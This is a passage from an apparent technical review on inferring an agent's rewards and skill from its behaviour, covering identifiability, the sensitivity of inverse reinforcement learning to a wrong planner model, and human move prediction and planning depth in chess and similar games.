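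A known reward for one action in a state, which economists call an anchor, turns Cao and colleagues' formula into an equation for the values V. One anchor per state gives as many equations as unknown values, so the observer can solve for V and then for the other rewards. Suppose the agent can also sit down at the fork, and the observer knows that this is worth nothing. If A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and β is 5, the agent goes left on 22% of visits, goes right on 78%, and sits down about once in 260. The log-odds of going left rather than sitting down are 4.05, which equals β × 0.81 × A, so A is worth 1. The same calculation for the right-hand path gives 2 for B. Without the third option, the observer learns only the difference in value between the two paths.

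A wrong anchor does not worsen the fit. If a rest is really worth 0.2, the observer who assumes it is worth zero estimates A at 0.75 and B at 1.62, and still predicts every choice perfectly. Rawat and Rust describe a more natural anchor from a study of people who read fiction in instalments. The researchers assumed that a reader who gives up the story gets nothing from it afterwards.

A deadline gives similar information. Apart from any final payoff, the agent has no future rewards to consider at the last step, so its choices there reveal differences in immediate reward. At earlier steps, its choices depend on the same rewards over a longer horizon. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the agent can be in any state at the same late moment and its possible action sequences lead it to spend time in sufficiently different mixtures of states. If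 the mixtures are too similar, the reward remains ambiguous.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

Observing the agent in a second environment helps because rewards that explain its behavior equally well in the first can predict different behavior in the second. The observer writes Cao and colleagues' formula for each environment and sets the two rewards equal. In the three-state world this gives six equations in six unknowns, which are the three state values in each environment. The reward can be recovered at best up to a constant, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change the behavior of an agent that never stops. The environments are sufficiently different if only this constant remains undetermined.

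The shortcut at the fork provides such a difference. The agent that values only the prizes keeps going right when the shortcut opens, which rules out the reward with the charge and the refund. Moving B two steps further away would not rule it out, because the agent would still pass the first square and the charge and refund would still cancel. Cao and colleagues warn that even when two environments differ enough in principle, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant.

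*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which two environments determine the reward up to a constant. According to Rawat and Rust, its results also imply that a learned reward is safe to use in new environments if the dynamics vary enough, even before the observer has fully identified the reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer design the environments. The agent is optimal and its reward depends only on the state. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner. The agent's choices show which state it prefers in each pair, so each round eliminates half the states. With 100 states, the observer can find the best one in seven rounds and the worst in seven more. In each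 remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Changing the odds until the agent switches shows where that state's reward lies between the best and worst rewards. Ten rounds are enough to locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between them.

Suppose the worst state is an empty field worth 0, A is worth 1, and the best state is B, worth 2. The agent gives up A for a gamble between B and the empty field once the chance of B passes one half. The method still cannot determine the scale of the rewards or rule out an agent that wants nothing.

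Amin and Singh consider full control of the dynamics unrealistic, so they also tested an observer who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. For the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5.

### A second choice at the fork

One experiment of this kind is to move a prize. Suppose the observer puts B 3 steps away, leaves A at 2, and sees the agent take B. If the agent is optimal, 0.73 B is at least 0.81 A, so B is worth at least 1.11 A. Combined with the upper limit from the left turns at the original fork, this puts the value of B between 1.11 A and 1.52 A.

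If the agent searches only four steps ahead, the new choice gives the same lower limit, because the agent finds both prizes and compares them. But the left turns at the original fork still give no upper limit, because the agent's search doesn't reach B from there.

Further choices do not necessarily correct an observer who assumes the wrong planner. Suppose prize B is worth twice as much as prize A, and the agent searches only four steps ahead. With A 2 steps away, the agent takes B when it is 4 steps away but chooses A when B is 5 steps away. An observer who believes the agent is optimal would infer that B is worth between 1.23 and 1.37 times as much as A. This narrow range fits every choice but excludes the true ratio of 2. Moving both prizes, the test for a search limit described earlier, would expose the error.

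### Beliefs from known rewards

Knowing the reward reduces the problem but does not solve it. In the three-state world, an observer who knows the reward, β and γ must still infer twelve unknown numbers that describe the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. Each task with a different known reward supplies three more probabilities, so the observer needs at least four tasks. Reddy and colleagues' training tasks rely on this principle.

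Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reduced the number of unknowns instead. They studied whether professional players serve to the left, to the right or at the receiver's body. They set the reward to 1 for winning a service game, the run of points in which one player serves, and 0 for losing it. The server's beliefs are the probabilities they assign to a serve in each direction landing in, and to winning the rally if it does. These beliefs can vary across 324 states, defined by the score and the directions of earlier serves, but the model describes them with only 32 parameters. It calculates the value of each direction by working backwards from the end of the game, then converts these values into choice probabilities with a Boltzmann rule.

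The inferred beliefs depended on how far ahead the model assumed players plan. When Rafael Nadal served to Roger Federer, he won 79% of his service games. A model in which Nadal plans the whole game could explain his serves only with pessimistic beliefs, under which he would win 64%. A model in which he plans only the current point explained them better, with beliefs under which he would win 81%. Across ten pairings of elite players, the whole-game model fit best in one and the current-point model in four.

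Anderson and colleagues also estimated the true chances without assuming that the players choose well. Under these estimates, the best strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, if Djokovic did not adapt. A strategy that considered only the current point would do as well. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the poor serves mainly to false beliefs rather than a failure to plan. However, the same 32 parameters have to explain both where the players served and which points they won, so the estimated beliefs are pulled towards the truth.

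### Judgements from people who may be mistaken

People can also judge behaviour, and their judgements carry different information from behaviour itself. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares stretches of behaviour of any length and makes Boltzmann errors with a known β. With unlimited comparisons, the person's answers determine the reward of every possible move. The errors help because their frequency shows how much two options differ in reward.

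Whether a person's preferences reveal their goal depends on how they compare the options. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Someone who adds up the rewards within each clip prefers the first, because the crash has not happened yet, while someone who judges how far each driver fell short of the best available decisions prefers the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited judgements of the second kind determine a reward with the right optimal policies. Comparing summed rewards over clips of equal length does not always do so, because adding the same amount to every step leaves each comparison unchanged but makes a longer journey more attractive. The second account also predicted people's preferences better in a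 grid game, but it assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what an observer can learn from a person who misjudges what happened. In an experiment they cite, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. An observer who knows that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball can infer that they were praising the grasp, not the hand's actual position.

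In Lang and Forré's model, a person scores an agent's journey by the features they care about, such as whether the agent collected A or B. The score is the sum over features of how much the person values each one, times how strongly they believe it to be present. Suppose a person watching through fog gives a journey to A a score of 1, and a journey to B a score of 0.6 because they think there is only a 0.3 chance that the agent collected B. An observer of these scores who knows that belief can divide 0.6 by 0.3 and learn that the person values B at 2. If the person believes that every journey to B ends with nothing, they score it 0 whatever B is worth to them, and the observer learns nothing about B's value.

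Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the scores determine the value of every possible journey. This holds if weighted sums of the feature strengths the person believes in can reproduce the actual feature strengths of every possible journey. The beliefs may all be wrong, as they are in the fog, but they must vary enough.

Nobody has an exact list of the features that a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré also look for a weaker requirement. They show that the observer can use a richer model in place of the true one if the richer model is complete and can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows. Making a model richer helps it represent these combinations but makes completeness harder to achieve, because the same scores must determine more unknown values. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model,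 and leave the experiments to future work.

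## What happens when the assumed bias is wrong

An assumed planner can predict an agent's behaviour well and still lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every time, but even minor errors in its account of how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing between the models by predictive accuracy alone would then select the wrong goal.

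Someone who works towards a goal may do the work differently from someone who enjoys it, and a program that knows the goal might predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable, but they point out that similar hopes failed in language modelling, where models that ignored grammar predicted the next word better than models built on sentence structure.

Two groups have since worked out how much a small error in the assumed planner can distort the inferred goal, and their answers differ.

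### When a small error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies an observer who picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under an assumed planner. It measures the assumed planner's error as the divergence between the agent's real policy and the policy the assumed planner gives for the same reward.

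In the worst case, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the agent's actual policy almost matches the assumed one in every state and for every reward. In one example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its reward favours either low or high numbers. It behaves as the observer assumes, except that when it prefers low numbers, it hugely overrates a tiny interval around 1. An observer who has seen only one choice, a 1, concludes that the agent likes high numbers. Narrowing the interval makes the two policies as similar as we like, but the agent then hardly ever picks a number in it. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

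Their second result covers better-behaved planners. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then on average over possible records

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the divergence between the real and assumed policies under the true reward, averaged over the states the agent visits. The constant c is the smallest curvature of the log-probability of any action as the reward changes, and it must be above zero for both planners. This condition means that if an action becomes less likely as a prize gains value, it cannot become more likely again as the prize keeps gaining value.

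Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and β is 5, and the agent's γ is 0.89 while the observer assumes 0.9. The agent goes left 27% of the time, where the observer's planner would give 22%, so D is only 0.006. With unlimited data and A known, the observer estimates B at 1.90. The bound limits the error to 0.11 if the observer knows that B is worth between 1 and 2, but the limit rises to 1.1 if B could be worth up to 4. An agent that valued B at 4 would almost always go right, so small changes in B would hardly affect its choices, and c is close to zero.

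Some simple problems violate the condition on c. Suppose the left path leads to a choice between prizes worth θ and 10 − θ, and the right path leads to a prize worth 6 at the same distance. The agent prefers left if θ is below 4 or above 6, and right if θ is between 4 and 6. Hong and colleagues give a small grid with the same pattern.

They also bound D for two common mistakes. With n actions and a largest reward of M, a wrong discount factor γ̃ in place of γ gives

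D ≤ 2nM × |γ̃ − γ| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ))

For wrong dynamics, the limit is 2nM/(1 − γ)² times the largest gap between the transition probabilities the agent believes in and those the observer assumes. Both limits shrink in proportion to the mistake, so a better model of the agent's patience or beliefs tightens the limit on the error in the goal. But the limits are very loose. At the fork, the first limit allows D to be as large as 36 once β is absorbed into the rewards, while the actual value is 0.006.

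Their experiments varied the size of one bias at a time. In three small grids, a simulated agent could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a smaller reward nearby. The agent either underestimated its chance of slipping or discounted future rewards too heavily. The observer, which accounted for neither bias, had to infer the goal's value. In *Lunar Lander*, the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from the behavior of a simulated pilot that misjudged its thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small divergences produced small errors in the inferred reward.

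In a test with people, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate ten players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The observer modelled behaviour as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. The more weight the mixture gave to the imitation policy, the more accurately the observer located the landing pad. This test is favourable because the mixture contains the policy that produced the data, which a researcher trying to improve a model of people would not have. The observer also had to infer only one number in every experiment.

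### When even a tiny error can be large

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which mismatches between assumed and actual behavior still allow a reward inferred from unlimited data to be equivalent to the true one. Their looser standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

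An observer who assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any mismatch with the agent's actual behaviour. One who applies the Boltzmann rule to ordinary optimal values infers the right best policies from any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But whether the rule uses ordinary or soft values, the observer can be wrong only about β and still rank all policies correctly.

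An error in β is harmless only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. If A is worth 1, nine left turns and one right turn imply that B is worth 0.70 when β is assumed to be 5, and 1.11 when it is assumed to be 10. Under both estimates, the left-hand path is the better choice at the fork. If both prizes are moved to two steps away, A is the better choice under the first estimate and B under the second.

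An error in γ or in the dynamics breaks both standards under all three planners, but that result doesn't show whether a slightly wrong γ gives only a slightly wrong reward. To measure how wrong the reward is, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Computing it involves removing differences that don't affect the ranking, such as shaping and overall scale, and measuring what remains. A small distance guarantees that a helper who pursues one reward loses little under the other.

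If the observer's discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or more, so the inferred reward may be no closer to the truth than a reward of zero everywhere. Any error in the observer's assumed dynamics has the same effect.

An error in γ causes trouble because shaping cancels out only at the right discount factor. Suppose the agent values the prizes at 1 and 2 as before, but also loses 90 for turning right and gains 100 one step later. The loss and the gain cancel for an observer who assumes a γ of 0.9. If the agent's γ is actually 0.89, they are worth −90 + 89 = −1 to the agent, which is enough to make it prefer the left-hand path. An observer who explains the agent's choices by the prizes alone then estimates B at 0.02. A larger loss and gain would have the same effect with a smaller error in γ.

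Small errors in the recorded policy can also cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. An agent that barely cares which prize it gets chooses almost at random, so a tiny error in the measured choice frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that excluding small rewards does not solve this, because a reward that consists almost entirely of a loss and a matching gain has large values but hardly affects what the agent does.

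### Why the two answers differ

The two groups make different assumptions about which rewards the agent can have. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and they test rewards with one unknown parameter. If only the prizes at the fork carry reward, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the estimate of B from 2 to 1.90, but the same error can change it to 0.02 if the agent may have any reward.

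Skalse and Abate object that many rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and that nobody has shown when the condition on c holds. They also reject measuring the difference between rewards by the distance between their parameters, because a reward and its double can be far apart yet rank every policy the same way, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a unique reward is strong, and treat ambiguity as a separate question.

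The pessimistic results also have a weakness, because a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to make a planner count as fragile. Skalse and Abate accept that an observer could avoid some of these results by ruling out such pairs in advance, as long as the true reward is not ruled out. For example, if only one move in the environment carries a reward, a wrong γ does not change which policies are best.

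How much optimism is justified therefore depends on what the observer knows about the form of the goal. An observer inferring the position of a landing pad can safely ignore rewards that add 100 to cancel a loss of 90. An observer inferring the goals of a person choosing a career would find it much harder to tell which rewards are absurd.

### Mistaking one bias for another

These results on small errors do not apply when the observer assumes the wrong kind of planner. If the agent values B at 2 but searches only four steps ahead, it always goes left, while the Boltzmann rule with β = 5 gives a left turn a probability of 0.22. D is then 1.5, which makes the bound too wide to be useful.

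In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested such cases in simulation. They created biased agents by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some agents misjudged the dynamics, some planned over a short horizon or discounted too heavily, and others had a distorted view of gains and losses. The observer chose among 64 possible rewards in each of 20 small random environments.

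With the correct planner, the observer often learned more from a biased agent than from an optimal one. Given 30-step records, this held at one or more strengths of every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses. A biased agent may act differently under rewards that would lead an optimal agent to act the same way. Suppose B is worth either 2 or 20 times as much as A. An optimal agent at the fork goes right in both cases. An agent with a γ of 0.5 goes left in the first case and right in the second, so the observer can tell the two cases apart from its choice.

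The same effect appeared in a simulated car that had to merge into traffic under one of four rewards. When the car planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whatever its reward was, so the observer learned almost nothing about the reward. When it planned three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and its behaviour removed half of the observer's uncertainty.

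Chan and colleagues caution that an observer needs a precise model of a biased agent to learn more from it than from an optimal one. When their observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β at 10, it inferred rewards so poorly that it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better, as was confusing a short horizon with a low discount factor. Shah and colleagues had blamed their neural network for the small gains from learned planners. Chan and colleagues instead gave the observer perfect models of the biases, to measure how much it could gain from better modelling.

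Some of the damage in these tests may come from the high value of β. Skalse and Abate find errors in β harmless when data are unlimited and rewards can take any scale, but such errors can matter when there are only a few choices and a limited set of rewards. Ghosal and colleagues prove that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If a person always picks the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β is assumed. If the person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With A worth 1 and B worth 2, the probability of a left turn is 0.44 at a β of 1, 0.22 at 5 and 0.006 at 20.

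Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise observers to guess low when they cannot measure β. Measuring it took little data in their experiments, which used four known rewards and five pieces of feedback for each. β also affects which evidence is worth collecting. When people chose very noisily, their comparisons between two courses of action were more informative about the reward than their demonstrations.

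### Keeping every reward that fits

A more cautious observer can assume only a limit on how badly the agent does, without committing to a planner. Suppose A is worth 1 and the agent's choice at the fork is at most 0.3 worse than the best choice. If the agent goes left, B is worth at most 2.09. If another agent with the same goal and limit goes right, B is worth at least 0.96. The observer keeps every value from 0.96 to 2.09, a range researchers call the feasible reward set.

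*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) develops this idea for several imperfect demonstrators who share a goal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on its loss, and the method keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator exceeds its limit. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set of rewards. The set can shrink to rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour best or nearly best, even if no demonstrator comes close to optimal. This requires every badly wrong reward to put some demonstrator over its limit, so the demonstrators must together cover enough of the environment and their declared limits must be fairly tight.

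Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how much the best behaviour would fall short under the inferred reward, so zero is a perfect score. With their method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method based on the Boltzmann rule stayed at about 0.55, because nearly all the demonstrators walked past each shortcut and the method treated the majority's behaviour as evidence of what they wanted.

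A similar test used a small language model that learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the trained model preferred a perfect answer to a slightly flawed one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The declared limits are assumptions and can be wrong. A limit that is too tight excludes the true reward, while one that is too generous excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. Even well-chosen limits allow useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, so the observer needs another rule for choosing a reward. Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor.

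### A specific bias or plain noise

The table shows what different observers infer about B when B is worth 2 and they know that A is worth 1. In ten visits each, the agent that searches only four steps always goes left, and the agent that plans well always goes right.

| Observer's assumption | From ten left turns | From ten right turns |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning, γ = 0.9 | At most 1.52 | At least 1.52 |
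| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 1 beats 2 by 400,000 to 1 | 2 beats 1 by 850,000 to 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 1 beats 2 by 4 to 1 | 2 beats 1 by 4 to 1 |
| Optimal planning, γ = 0.5 | At most 16 | At least 16 |
| Search limited to five steps | No limit | Impossible under this assumption |
| Loss of at most 0.3 | At most 2.09 | At least 0.96 |

A specific bias model can do as much harm as the assumption of optimal planning. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.5 allows for the first agent's neglect of B, although a search limit is the real cause, but overestimates B at least eightfold for the agent that plans well. An observer who assumes a search limit at least finds out about the mistake when that agent goes right, because an agent with the limit never would.

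A noise model with a low β and a limit on the loss both keep the observer from ruling out the true value for either agent, but with either method the observer learns little from the ten visits. A specific model of the bias is worth the extra risk when the observer has separate evidence for the type of bias, such as the agent's choices between prizes of known worth. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias often did better than one who made the Boltzmann assumption, even when the first observer was wrong about the strength of the bias.

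## Measuring skill when the goal is known

Suppose the observer already knows that the agent at the fork values B at 3 times A. Going right is worth 1.59 A and going left 0.81 A, so every left turn is a mistake that loses the agent 0.78 A. The observer now has to infer the agent's skill instead of its goal.

A left turn fits an agent that searches fewer than six steps ahead, puts the chance of finding B below 0.51, or has a γ below 0.76. With A worth 1 and β at 5, it also fits a habit of going left if the default probability is above 0.98. It does not fit hyperbolic discounting, because under the weight 1/(1 + kt), a reward six steps away counts for more than a third as much as one two steps away, however large k is.

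A second choice can narrow the list of possible explanations. If B is only two steps away, an impatient agent and one that searches two steps ahead both take it, but an agent that gives B less than a one-in-three chance still takes A.

Knowing the goal also fixes β. If the agent goes right nine times in ten and A is worth 1, β is 2.8.

Much of the work on measuring skill this way uses chess, because researchers can assume that players want to win, computers judge moves better than people do, and websites publish hundreds of millions of games. Chess also has a measure of skill, the Elo rating, which depends only on the results of a player's games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and the world's best players are above 2500.

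### Scoring moves against a chess program

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) estimated skill from players' moves instead of their results. They used Rybka 3, then the strongest chess program, to search each position 13 half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn) and value the available moves in pawns.

Their model player chooses at random, but prefers moves that lose little compared with the best one. If move i loses δ_i, then

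y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)

p_i = p_0^(1/y_i)

where p_0 is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The sensitivity s is lower for players who notice smaller losses. The consistency c is higher for players who more reliably avoid the moves they can tell are worse. Suppose the position is level and the only alternative to the best move is half a pawn worse. The values fitted to players rated 2700 give the worse move a probability of 17%, and those for players rated 1600 give it 26%.

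Players lost more per move in one-sided positions, so the loss δ_i counts each pawn for less there. Going from level to one pawn down counts as 0.69, while going from three pawns up to two counts as 0.29. Regan and Haworth suggest that this pattern reflects how people perceive value. It could also reflect the players' goal, since a player three pawns up will probably win even after losing one.

The researchers fitted the model to tournament games between players with nearly equal ratings. The table gives some of the results for 2006–2009.

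| Rating | s | c | Played Rybka's first choice | Average loss per move (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2300 | 0.111 | 0.485 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Players with the same rating had nearly the same s in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Regan and Haworth concluded that ratings had not become inflated, contrary to what many players believed.

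The program's skill limits the method. The researchers estimate that Rybka plays at a rating of about 2650 to 2700 at this depth, so when a player rated 2700 disagrees with it, the player may be right. The model also treats successive moves as independent, although players follow plans.

One correction may reflect players' limited search. When Rybka gave several moves the same value, players chose the first on its list more often than the others. Regan and Haworth speculate that this move had looked better at shallow depths. They propose extending the model to give each player a weight for every search depth, with stronger players weighting greater depths more heavily.

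### Errors against perfect play

Computers have worked backwards from finished games to find the result of every chess position with up to six pieces if both sides play perfectly, so moves in these positions can be assessed without relying on a program's judgement. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these tables, called tablebases, to find blunders in 24.6 million decisions from amateur online games and 880,000 from top tournaments. They define a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

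In a simple model that roughly fits both groups, amateurs were about 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and grandmasters about 100 times. If half of the legal moves are blunders, amateurs blunder about once in 16 decisions and grandmasters about once in 101. If every blunder is equally bad, this model is the Boltzmann rule, with a β of 2.7 for amateurs and 4.6 for grandmasters when the loss from a blunder is set to 1.

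The position affected the error rate more than the player's rating did. Raising the share of blunders among the legal moves by 0.2 increased errors by more than an extra 600 rating points reduced them. The researchers also trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using data where half the moves were blunders. Given only the number of sound moves and blunders available to the player and then to the opponent, it was right 75% of the time. It was right 55% of the time from the ratings alone and 53% from the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the position data did not improve accuracy. Among players facing exactly the same position, predictions from the rating were more accurate, at 62%.

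In some common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In these examples the player had a certain win, and a blunder could only turn it into a draw, so the blunders were not calculated risks.

No single β explains this, because raising β always makes the best action more likely, but search depth can. Suppose the agent at the fork finds a prize of 3 four steps along the right-hand path, but loses 5 two steps after that. An agent that searches two steps goes left for A, which is the correct choice. One that searches four steps finds the prize and goes right, and one that searches six also finds the loss and goes left.

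Time pressure had a smaller effect than one might expect. In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate rose sharply only when a player had about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even when facing the same position, presumably because they did not know what to do.

### Predicting the moves people play

A different line of work predicts which chess move a person will make, good or bad. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks called Maia, each on games by players in a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. Each network predicted best near the ratings it was trained on. The worst combination, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, was right 46% of the time, which equalled the best result of the conventional chess programs they tested. The researchers left out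 tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, because it tended to make the predictions worse.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the separate networks with a single network that receives both players' ratings. Allie, another successor, processes a game's moves in order, as a language model processes words. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) introduced Maia-3, which treats each square of the board as a unit of input, and compared these models on 884,049 positions from fast games on the website Lichess.

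| Model | Sees earlier moves | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Yes | 57.1% |

Two other models from 2026 have similar accuracy. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, steer a chess network with written instructions. The network predicted 55.5% of moves in their version of the Allie test, where Allie reached 56.4%. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports 55.2%, but on somewhat slower games, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

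Much of the recent gain in accuracy comes from information about the game so far. In Otter, adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4. Earlier moves almost never change which move is best, so they must help by revealing something about the player, such as a plan or a habit. This is evidence against models that treat mistakes as independent of one another, including Regan and Haworth's.

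No model could predict every move, because people do not always play the same move in the same position. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to estimate the resulting limit on accuracy in a simpler game. A model can also resemble a player in ways that accuracy does not measure. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 world champions and found that adding search lowered its accuracy but brought its style closer to theirs.

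These networks take skill as an input and do not separate goals from errors. They could estimate skill by finding the rating that makes a player's moves most likely, but a few moves provide little evidence. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) sorts players into seven skill groups from the first 16 half-moves and is right at most 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

### How far players look ahead

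Jacob and colleagues applied their inference budget model to chess, where each unit of budget adds one position to a search tree. They trained a network on about 6 million moves to predict players' choices and evaluate positions, then fitted the budgets separately.

The network alone predicted 42.06% of moves, and a search of 100 units for every player predicted 43.64%. Fitting how far each rating group trusts its search over its first impression gave 43.77%, and fitting search budgets gave 44.17%. The gain from 43.77% to 44.17% is about 48 of the 12,040 test moves, so it is weak evidence for the budget model. The inferred budgets do follow a sensible pattern, with larger budgets for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games.

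The most detailed measurement of depth comes from a simpler game, a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that scores a position by a weighted count of patterns, such as three in a row with a gap. The model then searches the most promising continuations first and drops the poor ones. It also skips some patterns at random to represent lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the search finds.

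When fitted to 40 people, the model predicted 41% of their moves. Although it was not fitted to response times or gaze, the size of its search correlated at 0.35 with how long people took, and the squares it considered correlated at 0.54 with where they looked.

Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points in total. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer lapses of attention account for 46. Depth also rose among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. People sped up with practice, so slower play does not explain the increase in depth.

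People given 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move planned further ahead when they had more time, but they played no better. According to the model, this was because they overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit.

The absolute depths are less certain than the increase with practice. The model estimates that most people plan four to six moves ahead, more than they report and more than earlier studies found. It stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice is settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower depths, and people's choices are not enough to determine which stopping point is right. The increase with practice appeared across a range of stopping points.

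*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study by van Opheusden and colleagues in an old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The results do not settle the debate, because the experts were also better at remembering the patterns that matter. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this better memory lets experts evaluate positions faster and so search deeper.

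Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found a loose parallel inside an eight-layer version of Maia-3. Raising the model's rating input from 700 to 2500 shifted the computation behind certain tactical moves 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper on average. However, a layer is not a move of look-ahead, and puzzles that needed more moves to solve did not show a larger shift.

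### What a rating, a temperature and a depth predict

Two agents can earn the same score for different reasons. Suppose the observer records many visits to forks where B is worth 3 and A is worth 1. B is four steps away on 80% of visits and six steps away on the rest. An agent that searches four steps ahead chooses correctly 80% of the time. So does an agent that sees everything but chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β at 1.29.

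| Distance to B | Searches four steps | Boltzmann, β = 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 100% right | 82% right |
| Six steps | 0% right | 73% right |

These agents would get the same rating. A rating predicts results well among similar opponents and needs no theory of how players think, but it does not predict which mistakes they will make. A temperature predicts how often an agent makes a mistake that loses a given amount of value. Using one requires a value for every action, and its size depends on the units of value, so a β measured in pawns can't be applied to a maze. A depth predicts which mistakes the agent makes and when they disappear, but it depends on an assumed search procedure. Jacob and colleagues count positions examined, while van Opheusden and colleagues count moves along the best line. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* counts how many gems a person plans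 to collect next in a puzzle, and notes that planning depth has no unique definition.

### Players who want something other than a win

All these estimates assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. If the agent at the fork values B 1.4 times as much as A, going left is its best choice, but an observer who believes it values B 3 times as much will wrongly conclude that it lacks skill.

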